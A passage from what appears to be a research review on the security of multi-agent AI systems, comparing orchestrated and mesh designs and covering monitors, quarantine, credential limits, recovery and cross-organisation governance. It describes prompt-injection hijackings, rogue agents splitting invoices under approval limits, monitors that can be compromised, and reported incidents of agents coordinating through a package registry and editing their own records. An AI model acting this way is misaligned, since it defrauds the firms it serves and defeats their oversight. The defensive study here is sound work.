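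In the browser, a star with one worker completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, but a star with two specialists completed almost four times as many. In coding, adding more specialists seemed to reduce harm, possibly because several of them could still run code and judge what it did. A company that tested only for useful work could easily pick a dangerous version, because the browser specialists completed 95 to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent and 81% for the mesh.

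Letting all the agents see the full history of actions and reasoning had no consistent effect on harm. With GPT-4o, the share of coding attacks completed rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. The share of desktop attacks completed rose from 13.6% to 18.2% in the mesh, and the browser results barely changed. Chance could account for any of these changes. Shared history had a clearer benefit for ordinary work in the browser mesh, which completed 41 of the 42 harmless tasks with it and 34 without it.

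### How much the model matters

GPT-5.4, the most recent model in the study, completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in every design. With four specialists, the GPT-5.4 orchestrator refused 93% of requests at the planning stage, the same rate as the single agent, so the specialists rarely received a fragment of a task to judge. Refusal by the orchestrator therefore seems a simpler explanation for most runs than Hagag and colleagues' suggestion that models with strong safety training can recognise harm from a fragment.

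The earlier 3% figure also counts only completed tasks. When the GPT-5.4 orchestrator wrote a detailed plan and handed it to one worker, it refused only 61% of requests at the start, and 28% of runs included at least one harmful action, compared with 3% for the single agent. The design therefore affected GPT-5.4's behaviour, even though the agents seldom completed the tasks.

Good browser results didn't carry over to the desktop either. Of 44 harmful desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed five (11.4%) as a single agent, three (6.8%) in the star with four specialists, and seven (15.9%) in each of two of the stars with one worker.

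The designs' effects varied among weaker models. In the browser, Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful tasks alone, 37% in a star and about 20% in a chain or a mesh, which resembles GPT-4o's pattern. Llama 70B completed 27% alone, 35% in a star, 26% in a chain and 36% in a mesh, so the mesh, which looked safest with GPT-4o, was among the least safe designs with Llama.

### Ready-made frameworks

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-4o agents, mostly with malicious requests, but used frameworks that developers can download. One of these, LangGraph, comes in a centralised and a distributed version, so comparing the two avoids some of the differences between products. The figures are again the share of harmful tasks the agents completed.

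| Test | Single agent | Magentic-One (centralised) | LangGraph (centralised) | LangGraph (distributed) | Swarm (distributed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | 62.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% | 24.5% | 73.0% |
| Harmful web tasks | 46.0% | 33.6% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Harmful use of tools | 57.3% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 27.6% | 65.9% |
| Injected instructions | 81.5% | 92.5% | 75.6% | 84.0% | 99.0% |

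LangGraph's distributed version ran less than half as much harmful code as its centralised version. The two were level on web tasks, and the distributed version did worse on the other two tests. Two centralised frameworks, Magentic-One and LangGraph's centralised version, differed by 31 percentage points on harmful code, compared with 28 points between LangGraph's two versions.

Arora and colleagues conclude that distributed systems do better on tasks that depend heavily on context, such as the web tasks, because each agent can see the task's purpose and refuse. Their figures only partly support this, since centralised LangGraph did about as well as either distributed system. How much of the task the agents could see may have mattered more than whether they had an orchestrator. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives its web agent single actions, such as clicking a button, and no agent objected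 in 66% of its web runs. LangGraph's orchestrator passes on more of the task, and no agent objected in 30% of its web runs.

An agent's refusal also has to stop the harmful task. In one LangGraph run, a worker refused a harmful task, and the orchestrator gave it to another worker, which completed it. Magentic-One had a related fault. When its planner refused to write a plan, the system still called the workers. They usually refused too, but only because of the model's training, since the software had let the task continue.

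### From a malicious user to a hijacked agent

Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, and they say injected instructions or a hostile agent inside the team may interact with the design differently than such users do. In the purchasing system, a malicious user would be a buyer who asks the agents to pay a firm he secretly owns. The results are only indirect evidence about a web reader hijacked by a supplier's page, or a payment agent that splits an invoice to meet a deadline.

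Seeing the whole task could help in these cases too, but the direct links in a mesh could make it easier for hijackings to spread. We can't tell from the browser results which effect is larger.

The injection test by Arora and colleagues comes closer to hijacking because it adds malicious instructions to a harmless user task. However, it puts them in the user's prompt, which a model has more reason to obey than a web page. Centralised LangGraph followed the malicious instructions less often than distributed LangGraph, but Magentic-One, which is also centralised, followed them more often than either.

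Triedman and colleagues also found mixed results when they tested attacks from hostile web pages. In AutoGen, the attacks succeeded more often without an orchestrator when the agents ran on GPT-4o, but less often when they ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### A faulty agent inside the team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make errors the other agents were unlikely to notice, or altered its messages after it had written them. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write code, solve maths problems, translate sentences and judge answers.

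Faults reduced performance by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where agents discussed the task under a higher-level agent, such as a judge who chose between two debaters. The average drop was 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in linear teams, where the agents form a chain. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. These results are the best-known evidence in favour of a central decision-maker.

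The six systems also differed in other ways. The judge received answers from two debaters working on the same question, so a sound answer was still available when one debater was faulty. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent produced a second version. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so half the team was faulty. One linear and one flat system did only coding, the task that faults harmed most.

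Huang and colleagues never made the judge faulty, so their result supports having a reliable agent compare several answers. It doesn't cover a hijacked or rogue coordinator, the case with the largest losses in the earlier hub calculation.

Agents with rewritten instructions also did more damage when they ran on a more capable model. They lowered performance by 18.2% with GPT-4o but 11.4% with GPT-3.5, partly because the GPT-3.5 agents lost track of those instructions when other agents asked for corrections. Altering the messages directly did about the same damage with both models, lowering performance by 12.1% with GPT-3.5 and 11.3% with GPT-4o.

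A hub may stop being an advantage when the fault can copy itself. In the CORBA experiment, the star topology did worst. Huang and colleagues' judge only had to pick the better of two answers, whereas CORBA's hub had to recognise a harmful message and refuse to pass it on. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study, NetSafe, as showing that topology changes how far an attack reaches.

### Mistakes and lost messages

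Two further studies included no attacker. Their results can suggest how a fault spreads, but they don't measure how well a design resists an attacker who chooses faults to do damage.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, task instructions and computing budget the same. It reports "error amplification" of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in centralised teams, with a single agent set at 1. These figures do not prove that central control cuts errors to a quarter.

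That reading would be wrong for two reasons. First, the independent agents never talked to each other, and the system just joined their answers, so they weren't a distributed team in the sense used here. Agents that debated directly scored 7.8. Second, the measure uses the text the agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and doesn't count wrong results. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0/53.4). Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer had a significant link with success.

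The success rates themselves favoured neither design:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On these two tasks, the choice between a team and a single agent mattered more than how the team was arranged. Centralised and distributed teams both did far better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel, but far worse at the planning game, where each step depended on the last.

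In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested flat, sequential and hierarchical workflows with the same kinds of fault: messages that arrived late, damaged or not at all. Across more than 29,000 runs with these faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

Nearly all of this advantage came from one step, in which an agent sent its evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. When that message never arrived, the flat workflow's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others', because the receiving agent could get the evidence another way. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the three workflows' success rates were within 0.7 points of each other.

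The hierarchy that did best in Huang and colleagues' tests therefore did as badly as a chain here. The results are compatible because each successful design had a second source. The judge had another debater's answer, and the flat workflow had another route to the evidence. A company could add either to a centralised system without turning it into a mesh. Zhou and colleagues also found that the second route stopped helping when the same fault reached every route.

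In this study, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19 to 27% of the runs that had failed, while switching models rescued only 0.2 to 4.5%. The choice of model mattered much more when users made harmful requests. Better safety training can help a model refuse a phishing request, but it can't make up for evidence the model never received.

### Why the rankings conflict

| Study | What went wrong | Did best | Did worst | What else differed |
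|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagag and colleagues, browser, GPT-4o | Malicious user | Mesh | Star | Number of agents; how much of the task each could see |
| Hagag and colleagues, code, GPT-4o | Malicious user | Star, narrowly | Chain | Same, plus the order of the work |
| Arora and colleagues, LangGraph only | Malicious user or injected text | Depended on the test | Depended on the test | How the agents planned and shared context |
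| Huang and colleagues | One faulty worker | Hierarchy | Chain | Team size, duplicated work, tasks |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost or damaged messages | Flat | Hierarchy and chain | A second route for evidence |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes | Depended on the task | Depended on the task | Whether an orchestrator checked the work |

These studies measure different outcomes. A completed phishing email is a security failure, a mistranslated sentence is a loss of quality, and extra text is a loss of efficiency. Even the standard security measure, the attack success rate, is defined inconsistently. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and found that the 13 which calculated this rate used different definitions of an attempt and of success, so their results can't be ranked against each other. They recommend stating whether the rate is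 per agent, per message or per run, and reporting how far each attack got. Otherwise, an attack that failed at the first agent is counted the same as one that took over five agents before it was blocked.

The labels also cover several changes at once. Hagag and colleagues' star has an orchestrator and four specialists, whereas their mesh has four agents and no orchestrator. Moving from the star to the mesh removes an agent, adds direct links, takes away central control and shows every agent the whole request. Their explanation, that seeing the request is what matters, is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They could have done so by keeping the star and sending each specialist a copy of the user's request.

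### What a fair comparison would look like

Yang and colleagues propose removing one relation between agents and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a hostile web page leads the purchasing system to pay a thief, and the agent that reads the page can message the payment agent directly. The experimenter cuts that link and reruns the attack with the same models, instructions, tools and passwords. If the system pays the thief just as often, the link wasn't responsible. If the payments become rarer, the link made an existing weakness worse, and if they stop, the attack depended on the link.

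The experiment should also test a single agent with the same tools, as suggested earlier for Triedman and colleagues' attack. If that agent pays the thief as often as the team does, rearranging the team probably won't help. Of 21 works in Yang and colleagues' review that could have included a single-agent comparison, only six did.

Some failures, such as collusion, can't occur with a single agent, and cutting the link between two colluding agents removes the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. For these failures, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and varying the relation between the agents, for example by changing their coordination rules. They found 36 works that needed such a comparison and 12 that included one.

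For the purchasing system, the change from star to mesh could take three steps:

| Version | Change from the previous version | What a change in false payments would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A. The original star | None | Starting point |
| B. The payment agent also sees the buyer's request | More context | Whether knowing the purpose helps |
| C. The reader can also message the payment agent | One new link | Whether bypassing the orchestrator adds risk |
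| D. The agents decide among themselves who acts next | No central assignment of work | Whether central control itself matters |

The order of the changes could affect the result. Adding a direct link may do little harm once the payment agent knows what the buyer asked for, but a lot before then. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions. The experimenter would also have to repeat the tests with a hijacked orchestrator, and run ordinary purchases to check that a version that blocks all theft still pays suppliers.

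All this requires more runs than most of the studies above used. An experimenter needs about 200 independent attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. In Hagag and colleagues' desktop tests, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time against the single agent and 9.1% against the star, with 44 attempts on each. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 470 attempts on each.

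## How can a faulty agent be found, cut off and its effects undone?

Neither a centralised nor a distributed design reliably keeps agents from turning faulty, so a company also needs a plan to find a faulty agent, stop it from doing more harm and repair what it has already changed. This is easier when one organisation owns every agent, as the manufacturer does here, because the owner can read all the records and withdraw any credential.

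### What a central observer sees

When a rogue orchestrator splits an invoice between two payment agents, neither agent can see the whole amount, nor can a neighbour that deals with only one of them. An observer with both agents' records can add up the payments and notice that no manager approved the total.

Neighbouring agents may know more than a system-wide monitor about the part of the system they can see. The emailer has read a supplier's whole correspondence, so it may notice that a request to change bank details doesn't sound like the usual contact. Yang and colleagues point out that a system-wide monitor may have to rely on coarser logs, which might record only who wrote to whom and when.

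In a star, the messages already pass through one place. In a mesh, the company can collect them in one place by making each agent's software copy every message to a shared log. The system stays distributed because the log doesn't relay messages or assign work. Without the log, investigators have to piece events together from each agent's own records, including those of the faulty agent.

The order in which agents work also affects how easily a fault can be traced. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SentinelAgent* that when agents work in a fixed sequence, an unexpected result probably comes from the agent that has just run or the one before it. When an orchestrator chooses each agent during the run, investigators have to reconstruct the route for each run. If the agents also share a ledger, a false entry may have no effect until several rounds later.

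Investigators can usually trace a hijacking to a text the agent read, such as a hostile page. Once they find the page in the agent's history, they can search every other agent's messages and files for the same words. A rogue agent has no such text behind its behaviour, so they have to compare its actions with its instructions. They should then check other agents that run on the same model under similar instructions, because whatever led one agent to split an invoice could lead the others to do it too.

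### The risk of trusting one observer

He and colleagues built a central observer, also called SentinelAgent. It represents a system's activity as a graph in which the points are agents and tools, and the links are messages and tool calls. Language models check the points and links for problems such as injected instructions, and the software compares the route through the graph with known attack routes. If a route looks suspicious but the models find nothing wrong, a person decides.

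SentinelAgent detected attacks on an email assistant and on Magentic-One. The attacks on the email assistant followed the same route as ordinary replies, so the monitor had to rely on other signs, such as unauthorised recipients. Both were case studies, and He and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. In the Magentic-One run they present, the attack also uploaded a file to an outside server, so the case shows that the monitor can detect an attack but not that it can stop one in time.

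The design assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor. But the monitor reads the same hostile text as the agents, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it shares the weaknesses of the language model it runs on. Capable models can also weaken the systems that monitor them.

An orchestrator is an especially poor choice as the only observer, because if it is faulty, it will be reporting on itself. The company can reduce this risk by taking payment records directly from the bank and storing them where no agent can edit them. In a mesh, agents can report on each other, but a hijacked agent can also falsely report a healthy one.

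### Detecting faults from messages and uncertainty

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network trained to recognise attackers from agents' messages and who receives them. After each round of discussion, the neural network estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker. The software then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

The network identified attackers with more than 75% accuracy in most tests with poisoned memories, and more than 80% in tests on the Camel framework. Accuracy counts missed attackers and false alarms together, so we can't tell from these figures how many healthy agents a company would cut off.

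The defence often greatly reduced the share of agents affected. In a group of 65 agents, 51% gave malicious or wrong answers after three rounds without the defence, compared with 12% with it. On a set of common-sense questions with DeepSeek-V3, the defence cut the affected share from 74% to 29% in a star and from 55% to 31% in a chain, leaving the two almost level. But when the attack used malicious tools against Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence made results worse in all four topologies tested. In the star, the affected share rose from 17% to 25%.

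*BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. Each test group contained exactly three compromised agents, and the detector flagged the three that looked most suspicious. A company wouldn't know in advance how many agents were compromised, and the same rule would flag three healthy agents in a group with no compromised ones.

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, looked for signs of uncertainty instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an even spread means the model is unsure. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this spread whether a group of agents would fail its task. When failure looked likely, the software restarted the agents' conversation.

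The study calls an agent rogue if it causes the group to fail, even by mistake. In the study's main game, one agent knew what a culprit looked like, another knew what the suspects looked like, and they had to identify the culprit together. With the model Qwen-2.5-72B, allowing up to two restarts per agent raised the success rate from 59.8% to 72.2%, but also lengthened the average game from 23.9 turns to 42.5.

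Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms from games that used another model, Llama 3.1 70B. They found an identifiable fault behind 38 of them, most often false information that an agent had shared. The other 12 alarms (24%) may have been false. The false-alarm rate is a different measure, the share of healthy cases that trigger an alarm.

This method doesn't need a hub, since the software running each agent can measure that agent's uncertainty. It would probably miss a payment agent that splits an invoice with little uncertainty, or a hijacked agent that follows an attacker's clear instruction. G-Safeguard's training has a similar gap, because the attackers in it were instructed to spread false information, and a rogue agent may say nothing false.

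### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if faulty agents are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, of which 100 are faulty, and its detector catches 95% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. The detector would flag 95 faulty agents and 999 healthy ones.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 95 |
| Healthy | 99,900 | 999 |
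| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. In general, if *π* is the share of faulty agents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Small test groups can hide this problem. If three agents in a group of eight are faulty, about 98% of the same detector's alarms are true. If only one agent in 1,000 is faulty, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% to make even half of the alarms true.

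Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a detector checks a healthy agent after each of 100 rounds, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it has a 63% chance of flagging the agent at least once.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 90% of the agents that fail both checks are faulty, but requiring both failures catches only 90% of faulty agents instead of 95%. A second language model reading the same log may repeat the first one's mistakes, so a bank record would be a better check. Until somebody has looked at that record, the company can respond to an alarm with a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding the next payment. If it permanently removed every agent flagged by the first check, it would lose more than ten healthy agents for each faulty one.

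### Limiting what a faulty agent can do

The company can limit the damage before it knows which agent is faulty. The usual rule, called least authority, is to give each agent only the access its work requires. NVIDIA recommends that an agent never have more permissions than the user it works for. It also warns that permission to write files can amount to permission to run programs, because an agent could change a settings file that another program later executes. The agent's software should therefore let it write only to a folder where nothing can run.

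Credentials can carry limits too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes systems in which an agent can pass on only part of its own authority. The buyer's request could produce a credential for one order of air filters, up to £12,000, and the orchestrator could narrow it further for the payment agent. Another system rechecks the conditions for an action just before it happens, so it would refuse to pay a supplier whose account number had changed since the manager approved the payment.

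Limiting how long or how often a credential can be used matters because revocation may come late. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that an expiring authorisation caps the worst-case loss, but the amount a thief can take before it expires still depends on how fast the agent can act. A payment agent that can make two payments a minute, each of up to £10,000, could lose £600,000 in half an hour. If its credential covers only one payment, it can lose at most £10,000, however late the revocation arrives. Ding and colleagues cite a formal result that, for this reason, limits the number of unauthorised actions.

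The table compares these controls on two earlier examples, the hostile page with a request for a £400 deposit and the payment agent that splits the £11,400 invoice.

| Control | The £400 deposit | The split invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep bank credentials from the web reader | No effect, because the payment agent pays | No effect |
| Allow only approved payees | Blocks it, unless the thief's account is on the list | No effect, because the supplier is genuine |
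| Tie the credential to the order and check where each instruction came from | Blocks it, because the buyer never asked for a deposit | Blocks the second payment if the approval limit covers the whole order |
| Put the reader and the payment agent on separate networks | No effect, because the orchestrator carries the request across | No effect |
| Quarantine the faulty agent | Works only before the reader's report reaches the orchestrator | Works only before the second payment |
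| Revoke the payment credential | Works only before the bank pays | Prevents any payment not yet made |

Tying the credential to the order and its origin is the only control in the table that can stop both attacks without someone having to notice a fault first. It has to run in software outside the agents, because the orchestrator drops the origin when it shortens the reader's report. It would also delay a genuine deposit until the buyer approved it. Yang and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to preserve an instruction's origin and purpose when agents reword it.

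Separate networks still help against other attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were able to organise because they could all write to the same package registry, which they used to exchange messages. Giving each agent a read-only copy would have stopped them from using the registry this way, although they might have found another channel.

Like the limits on a single agent, these controls don't stop an agent from acting on false information. Ding and colleagues point out that poisoned memory can lead an agent to use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

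### Quarantine and revocation

G-Safeguard quarantines a flagged agent by cutting the links it uses to send messages to other agents. This stops it from misleading them but wouldn't take away its bank access, so the company also has to revoke the agent's credentials and block it from shared files.

In a star, the hub can isolate a faulty worker by refusing to relay its messages. In a mesh of 20 agents, the other 19 have to stop accepting the faulty agent's messages, and any that miss the notice remain exposed. A central credential service makes a mesh easier to control because it can withdraw the agent's access to tools in one step, even though it doesn't handle the messages.

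Isolating a faulty orchestrator is harder because the work stops with it. The company needs a standby orchestrator or a way for the workers to finish safely on their own. It also needs a way to reach the workers directly, because a hijacked orchestrator could withhold the order to stop.

An orchestrator may have started other agents and passed authority to them. Ding and colleagues describe a design in which a parent agent sends a regular signal, and its descendants lose their authority soon after the signal stops. An operator can then cut off the descendants by shutting down the parent, without having to find them. However, a faulty parent can keep its descendants authorised for as long as it runs, and if a healthy parent crashes, its descendants have to stop work too. Ding and colleagues also report that withdrawing authority passed along a chain of agents remains a largely open problem.

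How to replace a faulty agent depends on why it failed. A fresh copy of a hijacked reading agent is safe if the hostile text is gone from everything it will read. A fresh copy of a rogue payment agent may split the next invoice too, because it has the same model, instructions and deadline. The company has to change one of those or provide another way to get approval.

### Why removing the agent isn't enough

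Suppose the reader saves a false account number in the supplier file before the company shuts the reader down. By then the orchestrator has put the number in a summary, the emailer has quoted it in a letter, and the payment agent has scheduled a transfer. Shutting down the reader does not correct the file, summary or letter, or cancel the transfer. Yang and colleagues say that recovery requires finding everything derived from the fault, revoking the authority it has passed on, repairing the records and checking that the system is safe again.

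In one experiment, Barbi and colleagues reset only the step of the agent that triggered the alarm. Qwen's success rate was then 56.6%, no better than the 59.8% without any intervention. Restarting the whole conversation worked much better, perhaps because it also removed what the other agents had already read.

Restoring files has the same weakness. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring a database to an earlier state doesn't remove false conclusions from the text a model is working with. The payment agent could keep using the old account number until its software clears or corrects that text.

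A company can recover more reliably if it has recorded where its information came from. Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws everything derived from a bad record and restores only what passes a new check. The method needs a complete record of what was derived from what, which a summary can destroy. If the orchestrator condenses ten suppliers' pages into one paragraph, nobody may be able to tell which sentence came from the hostile page.

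A claim of complete recovery covers only what investigators found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explicitly measures completeness against the discovered descendants of a fault. If a false record has led to 20 others and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each, they have only a 36% chance of finding all 20. Even if they missed one, repairing every record they found would look like complete recovery.

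Hubs can make this search easier, because the orchestrator's log lists which agents received the false account number. But if the orchestrator itself is faulty, investigators can't rely on its log and have to treat every task it assigned as suspect. In a mesh, they have to combine records from all the agents. They should also pause all the agents together so that an infected one can't reinfect those already cleaned.

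If the agent went rogue, investigators have to determine when the misconduct began and check everything the agent did afterwards. It may have changed its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack, so investigators should date the start of the misconduct from a log the agent couldn't edit.

### Recovery can repeat the damage

Restoring a system can cause new harm. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice and the company then restores the agent to a state saved before the payment. The agent no longer has a record of paying, so it pays again. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent may word its second request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new. A restored agent may also regain permissions it had already used up or lost.

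To prevent this, software outside the agent has to keep a record of actions that can't be reversed. When the restored agent tries to pay again, the software gives it the earlier receipt instead of contacting the bank. If the original payment went to a thief, the company has to seek a refund, because restoring a saved state doesn't return the money.

*PropGuard* (2026) proposes repairing the agent where the contamination started, generating a clean response and then rerunning the later steps. This could work well for an unsent report, but for a purchase the company would first have to separate the steps that are safe to repeat from those that send money or emails. The repair also relies on a language model that reads the compromised agent's memory and messages, so hostile text in them could affect that model too.

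Researchers have tested recovery much less than prevention. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that only 27, about 6%, included a way to roll back changes. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, and a work can include such a mechanism without showing that it restores a system after an attack. Yang and colleagues also found fewer direct evaluations of recovery than of prevention and containment.

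### The cost in cooperation

Defences can make healthy agents worse at working together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated agents working towards a shared goal while an attacker used one of them to corrupt the rest. They tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of safely handling malicious messages. The defences made agents less likely to spread or carry out malicious instructions but tended to make them worse at collaborating, though this effect differed between defences.

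One likely reason is that legitimate work also includes unusual requests. An email agent that has become wary of them may stop the theft but also refuse a colleague's request to contact a new supplier. Such defences may do little about an agent that goes rogue on its own, since there is no malicious message for the other agents to refuse.

A check is worthwhile if it prevents losses greater than its cost. Suppose a check wrongly delays 2% of purchases, and each delay costs £50 in staff time. The check then costs an average of £1 per purchase. If it prevents one £11,400 theft in every 10,000 purchases, it saves an average of £1.14 per purchase, slightly more than it costs. If such thefts are half as common, the check costs more than it saves.

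The company can reduce the overhead of checking by putting the strictest checks where mistakes would do the most harm, such as on orders to the payment agent, and letting the agents exchange delivery dates freely. Yang and colleagues cite early work that ranks the links between agents by their importance to security, but it is unclear how well such rankings apply to other tasks, models and attacks.

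## Who can act when the agents belong to different organisations?

The manufacturer can search its own agents' records and cancel their passwords, but it can't do either for a supplier's agent. If that agent sends a false invoice, the manufacturer can refuse to pay, but any further action depends on other organisations. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, either by negotiating them or by joining a platform. In open environments, no central authority can set rules for everyone.

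### One false invoice in three settings

Suppose a hostile email hijacks a sales agent, which then sends the manufacturer's purchasing system a £9,400 invoice with a thief's account number. The amount is below the £10,000 approval limit. The sales agent could belong to another division of the manufacturer, a supplier on a shared marketplace, or a supplier that deals with the manufacturer over the open internet.

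| | Same firm | Shared marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the fault | The firm, from both agents' records | The supplier sees its agent's records, the buyer sees the invoice, and the marketplace sees what the agent sent to all buyers | The supplier and each buyer see only their own side |
| Who can stop the agent | The firm | The supplier can shut it down, and the marketplace can suspend it | The supplier can shut it down, and buyers can only block it |
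| Who can repair the damage | The firm, with the bank's help once the money has left | The marketplace can return money it still holds, and each firm corrects its own records | Each firm corrects its own records and relies on banks and courts for the money |

Even a single firm can struggle to find out who is responsible. If the sales agent works through an account that several teams share, the log shows which account sent the invoice but not which agent sent it or which team that agent belongs to. Reid and colleagues say that mature identity technology can already supply this missing information.

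A firm can also be wrong about which tier it is in. The manufacturer may think its purchasing system is internal because the emailer writes only to suppliers' staff. Once a supplier puts an agent behind its sales address, the system includes an agent that the manufacturer doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues count a division or team as an organisation if it has its own authority, so two divisions of the same firm may need shared rules if they can't inspect each other's agents.

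On the marketplace, no participant has the whole record. Forty buyers may each see one plausible change of bank details, while the marketplace can see that one agent gave all forty the same new account. To trace the cause, the firms need records they can match against each other. Each firm can sign the record of what its own agents did and add it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature makes it hard for the firm to deny later that it made the record, but the record may still be false.

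The marketplace can also hold each payment for a clearance period of, say, two days. This gives the manufacturer time to cancel, but only if somebody checks the invoice before the two days are up.

People have little experience with such marketplaces so far. The closest example Reid and colleagues give is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

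Without shared records, organisations can be slow to identify the agents behind an attack, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have identified the agents from its own records, but it connected them to the attack only a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

On the open internet, the manufacturer can block the sales agent's address, but the agent can return under another one. Researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A firm can either limit its own agent to a narrow task or let it deal more freely, but only through identity services and other infrastructure the firm trusts.

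An agent can also leave the marketplace's protection mid-conversation. If the hijacked sales agent gets the emailer to continue on a different chat service, the marketplace's log and clearance period no longer apply. The manufacturer can prevent this by letting the emailer connect only to services on an approved list.

### What the shared controls need

Four controls can work across organisations, and each depends on something that the organisations have to provide together.

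| Control | Use against the false invoice | What it needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Confirms that the invoice came from the supplier's agent | An issuer the buyer trusts, and a link from each agent to an accountable owner | Reveal that the agent is hijacked |
| Signed delegation | Shows that the agent may quote prices but not change bank details | A signing key the agent can't use, and a fresh check before payment | Prevent misuse of powers the agent does have |
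| Admission and expulsion | Keeps out unknown firms and suspends the sales agent | Lasting identities, evidence and a way to appeal | Remove the agent from other platforms |
| Shared incident reports | Warn other buyers before they pay | A contact at each firm, a common format and a willingness to report | Warn of a fault that nobody has noticed |

The fresh check matters because permissions change. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during the several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. A manager could cancel the order if both agents belonged to the same firm, but here the seller has a commitment it can rely on, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute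 process.

Expulsion needs an appeal process because what looks like fraud may be a misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues describe two agents that exchange a correctly formatted order for 18 units of coffee, dated 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent interprets the order as 18 crates on 3 July. A common message format doesn't prevent this unless the firms also agree on what each field means.

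Current protocols mostly help identify agents. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself to websites. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let an agent present a signed statement about itself that others can check, such as who owns it. Payment companies have gone further. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. Card networks already have rules for membership and disputes, which probably made this easier than it would be between organisations with no shared rules.

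Delegation through several agents is less settled. An agent acting for a person may start a second agent that calls a third. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats this case as an open question. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that identity systems do not yet provide answers as detailed as people and agents expect.

Public incident reports are often slow and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by the security company Manifold. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully disclosed for only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version for only 12%. Companies may have warned some victims privately sooner, but another buyer who relied on public reports would usually have learned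 of the false invoices too late.

### Official guidance in late 2026

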